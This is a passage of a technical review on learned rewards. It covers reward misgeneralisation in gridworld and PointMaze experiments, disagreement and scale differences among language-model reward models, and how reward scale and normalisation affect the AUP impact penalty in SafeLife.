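The second environment was a grid of 20 by 20 cells, split in half by a wall with a narrow gap, where the agent earns reward for staying in the inside half. McKinney and colleagues calculated a near-optimal policy for each learned reward directly, so any failure came from the reward rather than from poor training. Over 20 seeds, some new agents did much better than the first agent, but almost as many did much worse and earned close to nothing. (McKinney and colleagues call low scores frequent, but they give no overall failure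 rate.)

The first agents had rarely left the room, so the comparisons provided little information about the cells outside it. The reward network still assigned values to those cells. Occasionally it gave one of them a higher value than any cell inside, and the new agent then left the room to collect that reward.

Averaging five reward networks removed these failures, and every new agent did at least as well as the first. Random errors partly cancel in an average. If each of 200 unvisited cells has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1, the largest error is typically about 2.7 for one network and 1.2 for the average of five, so a false peak is less likely to exceed the true rewards. The ensemble hardly changed the first agent's performance, so testing only that agent would have missed the benefit.

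In a third environment, a 10-by-10 grid with a reward in one corner, longer training did not hurt the new agents, even though the EPIC distance between the learned and true rewards began to rise after 400,000 steps. A rising distance therefore does not always mean that agents will do worse in a given environment. It may still indicate that they would do worse in a different one, because EPIC also counts moves that the best policy never makes.

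### Imitating an expert in PointMaze

Gleave and colleagues found a larger gap with adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which learns a reward from an expert's behaviour instead of from comparisons. One network learns to distinguish the agent's moves from the expert's, the agent learns to make moves that the network classifies as the expert's, and the reward comes from the network's output. The table adds two sets of scores to the earlier PointMaze results, one for the agents that trained alongside the rewards and one for new agents in a maze with the wall moved. The new agents' scores are averages over nine seeds.

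| Source of the reward | Agent trained alongside it | New agents, same maze | New agents, wall moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, states only | −5.43 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Adversarial, states and actions | −5.05 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| Preferences | – | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| True reward | – | −5.19 | −6.59 |

The agents trained alongside the adversarial rewards did about as well as agents trained on the true reward, so their scores gave no sign of a problem. Gleave and colleagues conclude that these rewards are reasonable for the moves the first agent made but not for the different moves of an agent that starts from scratch. Adversarial training probably encourages this, because once the agent stops running into the wall, the reward network no longer gets examples of those moves and can stop giving them a low reward.

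The reward learned from preferences worked for new agents in both mazes, so freezing a learned reward and reusing it can work. The outcome depends on which behaviour the reward's training data covered.

### Do two reward models agree on rankings?

A reward model for a language model is usually a copy of that model with a new final layer, or head, that outputs a single score for an answer. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, trained ten such heads on the same 50,000 or so preference pairs. The variance of the ten scores for a single answer ranged from 3 to 14, and its median was above 3.8 on all four test sets, so a typical standard deviation was about 2 points. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a 2-point gap between two answers corresponds to an 88% chance that the higher-scoring one is preferred.

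The heads also gave different margins between the better and the worse answer in a pair. Banerjee and colleagues conclude that the heads had learned different preferences, because a constant can't explain different margins. But a difference in scale could explain them without changing any rankings, so the variance of the margins doesn't show whether the heads' preferences differed.

All ten heads used the same frozen network, so they are more like ten sets of weights on one encoder's features than ten encoders. With frozen features, the Bradley–Terry loss is convex, so enough training should bring the heads' margins together. Some of the disagreement probably comes from their random starting weights.

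Reward models differ more when more of the network is retrained. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) compares 25 reward models that performed alike on data similar to their training data but disagreed on other data. Pairs from different pretraining runs agreed much less than pairs that shared a pretrained model. The disagreement tended to grow as a language model trained on one of the rewards, because its answers moved away from the data the reward models were trained on.

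Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, compared ten public reward models that differed in base model, training data and size. Each model scored more than 7,000 things, people and concepts as answers to the question of which is the greatest ever. On average, two models put about 78% of pairs of answers in the same order. This corresponds to a Kendall's τ of 0.55, which is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in opposite orders. The top answer was "Unconditional love" for five of the models, "Sports bra" for one and the book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* for another.

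In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) trained reward models from Llama and Gemma on identical preference data, with identical settings, to isolate the effect of the base model. The Llama version ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success", higher, while the Gemma version ranked words about relationships, such as "love", higher. The two language models already showed the same contrast before any preference training. The gap between the reward models narrowed early in training on 77,000 pairs and then stayed constant. With about 100,000 pairs or more, the gap became small, but models built on Qwen still differed from both.

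The base model also matters when a new agent trains on the reward. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) trained the same language model with each of 17 reward models. Reward models from the same model line as the language model mostly worked well if their benchmark scores were at least decent. Those from a different line often failed to improve it, even with top benchmark scores. Benchmark scores predicted results well (a correlation of 0.87 across 113 reward models) when the reward model only picked one of 16 answers generated by the language model. A reward model that chooses well among existing answers may therefore still be a poor one to train on.

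### Scores on different scales

The ten public reward models also scored every word and word fragment that their vocabularies share, as answers to a similar question. Half of them are enough to show how much the scales differ:

| Reward model | Base model | Mean score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 27B, first version | Gemma 2 | −30.4 | 3.5 |
| Skywork 27B, version 0.2 | Gemma 2 | −9.3 | 1.0 |
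| QRM 27B | Gemma 2 | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| QRM 8B | Llama 3.1 | 16.6 | 3.1 |
| ArmoRM 8B | Llama 3 | 0.03 | 0.03 or less |

Even two versions of one model, from the same developer and with the same base, are 21 points apart on average. Malik and colleagues write that rewards are "not meaningfully comparable across reward models", and they convert each model's scores to ranks within a prompt before comparing them. Turner and colleagues used almost the same words about their encoder rewards.

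Anyone who wants to average several reward models has to put them on a common scale first. The usual way is to subtract the mean μ of a model's scores and divide by their standard deviation σ:

z = (r − μ) / σ

Suppose one model scores three answers 10, 12 and 14, and another scores them 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01. Averaging the raw scores ranks the answers exactly as the first model does. Standardising each model's scores first gives −1.22, 0 and 1.22 for the first model and 1.22, 0 and −1.22 for the second. The averages are then all zero, as they should be when two models disagree entirely.

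Recent methods compute μ and σ from different sets of scores. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses the scores in the current training batch. If a batch mixes several prompts, this leaves each prompt's undetermined constant in the scores. *DARC* (2026) uses the scores of the candidate answers to a single prompt, which removes that constant, just as subtracting level averages does for encoder rewards. But when a model gives all the candidates nearly equal scores, dividing by σ magnifies the tiny differences to the same scale as large ones.

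*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) avoids this by using separate calibration data. It also warns that converting scores to ranks doesn't by itself justify adding them up, because ranks don't preserve the distances between answers. Another option, which *CSPF* (2026) uses as a baseline, is to subtract the median from a model's standardised scores and then apply a log-sigmoid function. The function flattens out for high scores, so a high score from one model can't outweigh low scores from several others.

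None of these methods corrects an error that all the models share. In *Helping or Herding?*, reward models with the same pretraining overrated the answers that one of them had scored highest.

### How far the parallel with AUP goes

AUP also trains new agents on a frozen reward, and these agents reach states outside the random-exploration data that the encoder was trained on. Nobody appears to have tested directly whether the encoder's output is still useful in those states.

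A false peak like those in the 20 by 20 grid could distort the penalty. Suppose the learned reward is between −2 and 2 on familiar screens but 10 on one strange arrangement of cells. With γ = 0.97, staying at that arrangement forever is worth about 333, compared with about 67 for the best familiar screen. If the auxiliary agent finds this arrangement, its Q-values mostly measure how quickly it can get back there. The penalty would then discourage actions that delay getting back, and losing a green pattern that isn't on the way would barely affect it.

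There are reasons to expect a different outcome from the one in HalfCheetah, though. That reward was trained on too much skilled behaviour, so it failed new agents at the start. An encoder trained on random play has too little skilled behaviour in its data, so it should fail late in training instead. The reward network in the 20 by 20 grid also received each cell as a separate input, so it couldn't generalise from visited cells to unvisited neighbours. The SafeLife encoder receives images and may generalise better to new boards.

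Averaging is also riskier for encoders, because the sign of a latent feature is arbitrary, whereas human choices determine which direction of a reward is better. Averaging two encoders' standardised outputs could therefore cancel a feature that both had learned. A designer would have to align the signs first, or average the penalties instead of the rewards.

The HalfCheetah design would work for a direct test in SafeLife:

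1. Train ten encoders on separate random explorations of the same eight levels, and keep their decoders.
2. Divide each encoder's output by its standard deviation on a shared set of screens, so that the penalties don't differ merely in strength.
3. For each frozen encoder, train five auxiliary agents from different seeds, and an AUP agent on the Q-values of each.
4. Record side effects and points, and compare the encoders' outputs on screens from random play and from the trained agents.
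5. Repeat all this with encoders whose training screens come half from random play and half from a skilled PPO agent, keeping the total at 100,000.

At the reported speeds, this would take about 760 GPU-hours. If side effects vary much more between encoders than between agents that share an encoder, the learned reward is a major source of the variation. A sharp rise in the decoder's error on the trained agents' screens would show that those agents had reached states unlike the encoder's training data. If this matters, agents in the fifth step whose encoders were trained on skilled play should cause fewer side effects for the same number of points. If they don't, the gap in the exploration data is probably harmless in SafeLife, though it could still matter in a world too large for random play to cover.

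## Does the arbitrary scale of the reward change the impact penalty?

The reward's scale changes the penalty in the version of AUP that Turner and colleagues used in SafeLife. If a retrained encoder outputs values three times as large, every penalty triples, and an agent with λ = 0.1 trains as if λ were 0.3. The original version of AUP divided the penalty by SCALE to prevent this, but that method depends on rewards being positive, and an encoder's output can be negative.

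### What the penalty ignores

For one auxiliary reward, the penalty is |Q(s, a) − Q(s, no-op)|, so a change that shifts both Q-values equally does not affect it. Adding a constant b to the reward is such a change in a task that never ends, because it adds b + γb + γ²b + … = b/(1 − γ) to every Q-value. Potential shaping is another, because it lowers every Q-value in a state s by Φ(s).

Multiplying the reward by a positive number c leaves the best policy unchanged but makes both Q-values, and the difference between them, c times as large. The agent then trains on

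R(s, a) − λc · Penalty(s, a),

so only the product λc matters. The factor also speeds up the gradual increase in λ. With c = 3, the penalty reaches its intended final strength a third of the way through the last stage of training, which gives the agent less time to learn its task first.

The constant b no longer cancels if an action can end the level. Suppose the encoder outputs 0.5 on every screen, and the auxiliary reward stops when the agent reaches the exit. With γ = 0.97, leaving gives up 0.97 × 0.5/0.03 = 16.2 in discounted auxiliary reward. At λ = 0.1, the penalty for leaving is 1.6 points, more than the one point the agent earns for reaching the exit. Subtracting 0.5 from the auxiliary reward on every screen would remove this penalty.

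Reversing the sign of the reward changes the penalty in a way that no value of λ can undo. The best total under −R is minus the worst total under R, so the penalty now measures changes in how badly the agent could do under the old reward. In the green-block example, reversing the sign cut the penalty for destroying the block from 15.93 to 1.35 and raised the penalty for stepping away from 0.27 to 1.49, so the harmless move received the larger penalty.

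A designer could train one Q-network on R and another on −R, then average the two penalties, so that the result doesn't depend on which sign the encoder learned. In the example, destroying the block would have a penalty of 8.64 and stepping away 0.88. This requires another million steps of auxiliary training.

### SCALE, the original remedy

In the gridworlds, Turner and colleagues trained the agent on

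R(s, a) − λ · Penalty(s, a) / SCALE(s).

They suggest setting SCALE to either the penalty for some mild action or the sum of the no-op's Q-values over all auxiliary rewards. Their experiments used the sum, which requires the auxiliary rewards to be positive.

Dividing by the sum gave λ the same meaning in every level. Reaching the goal ends the episode, so all auxiliary Q-values drop to zero and the penalty equals SCALE. The ratio is then exactly 1, and the agent earns 1 − λ for finishing, whatever random rewards it has. An agent with λ above 1 therefore never finishes a level this way. (The default was 0.67.)

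Multiplying every auxiliary reward by a common factor c leaves the ratio of the penalty to SCALE unchanged, because c multiplies both, but adding a constant changes the ratio. Suppose the only auxiliary reward has a Q-value of 5 for the no-op and 4 for some action. The ratio is 1/5 = 0.2. Adding 1 to the reward at γ = 0.97 raises both Q-values by 33.3, so the ratio falls to 1/38.3 = 0.026. The auxiliary reward still defines the same goal, but the penalty is almost eight times weaker. Potential shaping causes a similar problem, because it changes SCALE by a different amount in each state.

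Dividing by a mild action's penalty removes both the factor and the constant. In the flat, stepping into the kitchen had a penalty of 1 and pushing through the passage had a penalty of 11. If stepping into the kitchen is the mild action, the push has a scaled penalty of 11, which doesn't change if both auxiliary rewards are tripled and increased by 5. Turner and colleagues prove that when SCALE is itself a penalty, applying the same positive affine transformation to all the auxiliary rewards leaves the agent's training reward unchanged. They also show that multiplying both the *primary* reward and λ by c preserves the best policy.

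They call these results "invariance properties". In his thesis, Turner calls them "equivariance properties", which is more accurate because the penalty itself changes with c.

The mild action's penalty must be well above zero in every state. In SafeLife, a step into a wall changes little or nothing, so dividing by its penalty would make every other action look extremely harmful. Another possible divisor is the gap between the best action's Q-value and the no-op's. It cancels the same changes, but it is zero in any state where the no-op is the best action for the auxiliary reward.

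Neither choice of SCALE works fully when each auxiliary reward has its own scale. Dividing by the summed Q-values gives a weighted average of the relative changes:

Σ_i |ΔQ_i| / Σ_i Q_i = Σ_i w_i · |ΔQ_i| / Q_i, with w_i = Q_i / Σ_j Q_j

Here Q_i is the no-op's Q-value for reward i, and ΔQ_i is the difference between the action's Q-value and the no-op's. Suppose the no-op's Q-values are 50 for one reward and 5 for another. The first reward then gets 91% of the weight. A harmless move that changes the first Q-value by 10% has a scaled penalty of 0.09, while damage that halves the second has one of only 0.045. This imbalance wasn't a concern in the gridworlds, where all random rewards lay between 0 and 1.

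| Change to the auxiliary rewards | No SCALE | Divide by summed no-op Q-values | Divide by a mild action's penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a constant, ongoing task | Same penalty | Different penalty | Same penalty |
| Add potential shaping | Same penalty | Different penalty | Same penalty |
| Multiply all by c | c times the penalty | Same penalty | Same penalty |
| Multiply each by a different number | New weighting | New weighting | New weighting |
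| Reverse the sign | Different penalty | Different penalty, possibly negative | Different penalty |

### Why SCALE doesn't suit an encoder

The SafeLife version averages the Q-differences, and Turner and colleagues don't explain why they dropped SCALE. They may have dropped it because dividing by summed Q-values would have been unsafe, though this is an inference. The KL term keeps the encoder's output centred near zero, so the no-op's Q-value can be small or negative. The axis on their auxiliary reward learning curves is marked from −0.4 to 1, which suggests that negative values did occur.

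A negative SCALE would turn the penalty into a bonus. Suppose every screen the agent can reach in a level has a negative latent value, and the highest is −0.2. The agent's best discounted total is then about −0.2/0.03 = −6.7. An action that lowers this total by 2 has a scaled penalty of 2/(−6.7) = −0.3. Subtracting a negative penalty increases the training reward, so the agent would have an incentive to cause damage. A SCALE just above zero would instead make the penalty very large. With a no-op Q-value of 0.01, a difference of 0.5 would become a penalty of 50.

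Without SCALE, λ has to convert units as well as set the strength of the penalty. Lindner and colleagues make this point about impact measures in general. They also note that λ can be read as the multiplier for an implied limit on total impact. Setting that limit directly wouldn't solve the problem, because a limit of, say, 10 units of auxiliary reward is as arbitrary as the units.

### How much room for error is there in λ?

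Turner and colleagues tried final λ values of 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 5 on append-still-easy. The agent became more conservative at 0.5 and stopped moving at higher values.

With exact Q-values, raising λ from 0.1 to 0.5 has the same effect as multiplying the auxiliary reward by five. The sweep therefore shows that scaling the reward up by a factor of five makes the agent noticeably more cautious, and a factor of ten makes it useless. The sweep doesn't show how quickly protection disappears when the reward is scaled down, because the lowest final value of λ was 0.1.

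Whether runs differ this much depends on whether Turner and colleagues applied a random weight to their single latent feature. If they did, one weight is at least five times as large as the other in a fifth of pairs of runs, and at least ten times as large in a tenth. Otherwise, the KL term keeps the output's overall spread more consistent across runs.

But the overall spread includes differences between levels, which the agent can't affect. If these differences make up 90% of the variance in one run and 20% in another, the standard deviation within a level is 0.32 in the first and 0.89 in the second. The same λ would then give penalties of very different strength, even though both encoders' outputs have a standard deviation of 1.

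A reviewer of the draft submitted by Turner and colleagues noticed that a heavier penalty (a larger λ) sometimes led to *more* side effects, and asked them to verify this. The λ sweep in that draft used only the last training episode, so the result may be due to chance. In the published version, they describe only an increase in caution as λ increases.

### The random projection had a much smaller λ

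The choice of λ also affects the comparison between the encoder and the random projection. Turner and colleagues gave the projection a λ of 0.001, a hundredth of the encoder's final value. The projection's larger units justify some reduction, but a hundredfold reduction may have been too much.

A rough estimate suggests that it was. A screen shows 25 by 25 cells on 350 by 350 pixels, so a two-by-two block covers 28 by 28 pixels. If pooling replaces each 10 by 10 square with one pixel, the block covers about 8 pooled pixels. Suppose destroying the block darkens each of these by 0.3. With an average weight of 0.5, the reward falls by about 1.2 per step. If the agent can't make up for this elsewhere, the Q-value falls by about 38 and the penalty is 0.04 points, just over 1% of the 3 points for filling a goal cell. With the encoder's final λ of 0.1, a drop of 0.012 in the latent value would produce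 the same penalty.

So the projection may have done worse on append-still-easy only because its penalty was too weak. Its better result on append-spawn is compatible with this explanation, because a small disturbance there can spread and eventually change many pixels. To compare the features themselves, one would have to vary λ for both agents and compare their side effects at equal reward.

### Can differences in scale explain the other results?

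Differences in scale could have contributed to the variation between runs. Turner and colleagues plot the 18 AUP runs on each task separately, then average them by curriculum, and conclude that AUP's performance seems sensitive to the levels in its curriculum. One reviewer had objected that several of the main results overlapped heavily between agents.

A new curriculum changes the encoder and possibly the scale of its output, but also the difficulty of the task and the number of fragile patterns. The plots by run and curriculum show only AUP, so without PPO's results on the same curricula, they don't show whether some curricula had a weaker penalty or harder levels. Within one curriculum, if the penalty's strength varies between runs, the runs with fewer side effects should also tend to earn fewer points. Differences in the quality of the Q-values could produce the same pattern, though.

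Scale is a poor explanation for the effect of adding levels. If the penalty had become too weak, AUP should have moved closer to PPO on both side effects and reward. Its side effects did rise towards PPO's level, but its reward fell from 98% of PPO's to around 80%.

The reward's scale also doesn't easily explain why agents with more latent features usually caused more side effects and earned more reward. If all the features were active and uncorrelated, the reward for Z = 16 would have a standard deviation of about 2.3, compared with 1 for a single unweighted feature. The penalty should then have been stronger, as if λ were 0.23. Collapsed features or poorly learned Q-values could have reversed this effect. The learning curves for every Z fit on an axis from −0.4 to 1, so the rewards for large Z may have been smaller than this estimate suggests.

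As of December 2026, no published study appears to have changed only the scale of an auxiliary reward and measured the effect on AUP. The λ sweep shows the effect of a known change of scale, but nobody has reported how much the scale varies between encoders.

### Standardising the encoder's output

The remedy that needs the least compute is to standardise the encoder's output on the stored exploration screens before learning any Q-values. This takes one pass through the 100,000 screens, and the reward function stays fixed for the rest of training. Using the standard deviation within levels would remove the problem of differences between levels.

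Burda and colleagues take a similar step in random network distillation with the *input* to their random network. They first run a random agent for a small number of steps to get initial estimates of each input's mean and standard deviation, then standardise the inputs and clip them to between −5 and 5. They consider this crucial because a random network's frozen weights can't adapt to the scale of the data, and its output could otherwise carry very little information. The same precaution would make sense for an auxiliary reward based on random features.

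Auxiliary rewards with standardised outputs can still produce different penalties, because the penalty depends on how much the agent can change its future reward. Two features with the same spread during random play can differ greatly in this respect. For example, if one feature tracks a pattern that flickers regardless of what the agent does and another tracks a block that the agent can permanently destroy, only the second will produce large Q-differences.

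### Normalising the Q-differences

A more direct remedy is to measure the penalties themselves. After auxiliary training, the designer can record |Q(s, a) − Q(s, no-op)| for many states and actions, and divide all later penalties by the average, m:

Penalty(s, a) = |Q(s, a) − Q(s, no-op)| / m

Dividing by m gives a typical action a penalty of 1, so λ is the number of SafeLife points deducted for such an action. The factor c cancels, as do constants and shaping in an ongoing task. This is similar to dividing by the penalty of a mild action, but a single average over many states is much less likely to be close to zero. If there are several auxiliary rewards, each gets its own m, so none dominates because of its units.

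The main drawback of dividing by m is that it can magnify estimation errors. Suppose a badly trained Q-network gives nearly the same value to every action, with random errors of around 0.01. Without normalisation, its penalties would be negligible. Dividing by m turns these errors into penalties of ordinary size, which discourage actions arbitrarily. The designer should therefore check that the auxiliary agent has learned something before normalising its penalties.

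The average also depends on the states it covers. In a calm level, most actions have small Q-differences, so m is small and any real damage gets a very large penalty. Using the same states and actions for every run on a curriculum would at least make those runs comparable.

### Running estimates of scale

Researchers who use exploration bonuses often have to rescale a reward while the agent is still learning, as Burda and colleagues did with their running estimate of the spread of returns. *Adventurer*, which takes its bonus from a generative network, uses a different formula. In *Adventurer* (2025), the normalised bonus is

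(B − μ_B + μ_task) / σ_B,

where μ_B and σ_B are the bonus's running mean and standard deviation, and μ_task is the running mean of the task reward. The resulting spread is about 1 however much the task reward varies, so the method still needs a coefficient to balance the two.

PopArt, which *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (2016) introduced, applies the idea to value estimates. The network learns a normalised value g, and the actual estimate is

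f = σg + μ,

where σ and μ follow the scale and average of the values the network is trying to predict. Whenever they change, PopArt adjusts the last layer so that f stays the same. For example, if μ rises from 20 to 30 and σ from 5 to 10, an estimate of 25 changes from g = 1 to g = −0.5, since 10 × (−0.5) + 30 is still 25.

PopArt alone wouldn't fix AUP's penalty, because it deliberately preserves the original units of f. The designer would have to use the normalised outputs instead:

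|g(s, a) − g(s, no-op)| = |Q(s, a) − Q(s, no-op)| / σ

This makes σ a kind of SCALE that is always positive. In practice, σ also needs limits. *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018) keeps σ between 0.0001 and 1,000,000 to avoid numerical problems, and *Return-based Scaling* (2021) uses limits of 0.001 and 1,000.

Scale can also affect how well the agent learns its Q-values in the first place. *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (2026) reports a test on the simple game Catch, with 12 seeds per setting. A2C, a relative of PPO, learned with and without PopArt at three reward scales:

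| Reward multiplied by | Score, A2C | Score, A2C with PopArt |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.005 |
| 1 | 0.993 | 0.975 |
| 1,000 | 0.002 | 0.996 |

PopArt restored learning when rewards were very large, but not when they were very small. A very small auxiliary reward might therefore need standardising before training, even with PopArt.

There are reasons to expect less sensitivity in SafeLife. The scales there probably differ by much less than a factor of a thousand. Turner and colleagues also trained with Adam, an optimiser that adapts its step sizes, and *Return-based Scaling* reports that Adam seems to neutralise many differences in scale when a network has a single value output. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026) proves that scaling or shifting the reward doesn't affect standard policy-gradient learning if each batch of returns is standardised, but Turner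 and colleagues don't list standardisation among their settings.

*K-Score* (2026) describes how running estimates become unreliable when the distribution of rewards shifts during learning, as it does whenever the policy changes. For AUP, if the estimate kept changing during the last stage, the penalty for the same action would drift, on top of the planned increase in λ. Since the encoder and the Q-network are both frozen by then, the designer can freeze σ as well.

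### Several rewards at once

Researchers training language models with several rewards have run into both weaknesses of SCALE. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) describes two problems with normalising only the sum of the rewards. The reward with the largest scale dominates the shared denominator, and rewards that move in opposite directions can shrink it towards zero, which magnifies noise. Summed Q-values could fail in the same way. For example, if the no-op's Q-values were 10 and −9.9, SCALE would be only 0.1.

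*GDPO* (2026) avoids this by normalising each reward separately over a group of answers to the same prompt. It then sums the results and normalises the total over the whole batch, so that it doesn't grow with the number of rewards. The equivalent for AUP is to give each auxiliary reward its own m. AUP already averages over the auxiliary rewards, so its penalty doesn't grow with their number.

Rewards with equal scales can still have unequal influence. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that positively correlated rewards still reinforce each other after normalisation. Auxiliary rewards from one encoder are likely to be correlated, because all their weights are positive. If seven of eight rewards track the sunlight and one tracks the vase, the vase counts for at most an eighth of the average. A designer could remove the correlations first, but this would also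 magnify any small, noisy differences between the rewards.

### Retuning λ instead

The alternative to normalising the reward is to search for a new λ after every change of encoder. *World Model Agents with Change-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2025) used a grid search to set the coefficient of an exploration bonus for two algorithms in two environments, with one training run per candidate. The best coefficient was 0.0025 for both algorithms in Minigrid, but 0.005 for one and 0.001 for the other in Crafter.

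Normalisation doesn't remove the need for such a search either. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) notes that published coefficients are hard to compare because researchers scale their bonuses differently. Its bonus was divided by a running standard deviation, yet making the coefficient 3.3 times as large destroyed performance. A common scale lets a designer start from a coefficient that worked before, but it may be wrong for a new task.

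Trying each new λ in AUP requires repeating the last stage of training, which takes 3.9 million steps, or nearly five GPU-hours at PPO's speed. The designer also needs a measure of side effects to choose between the results. SafeLife provides one for testing, but AUP is meant for situations where nobody can list the side effects in advance. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* replaces this search with a rule that adjusts λ after every action. The rule compensates for changes in the penalty's size, but it requires someone to observe whether each action caused harm.
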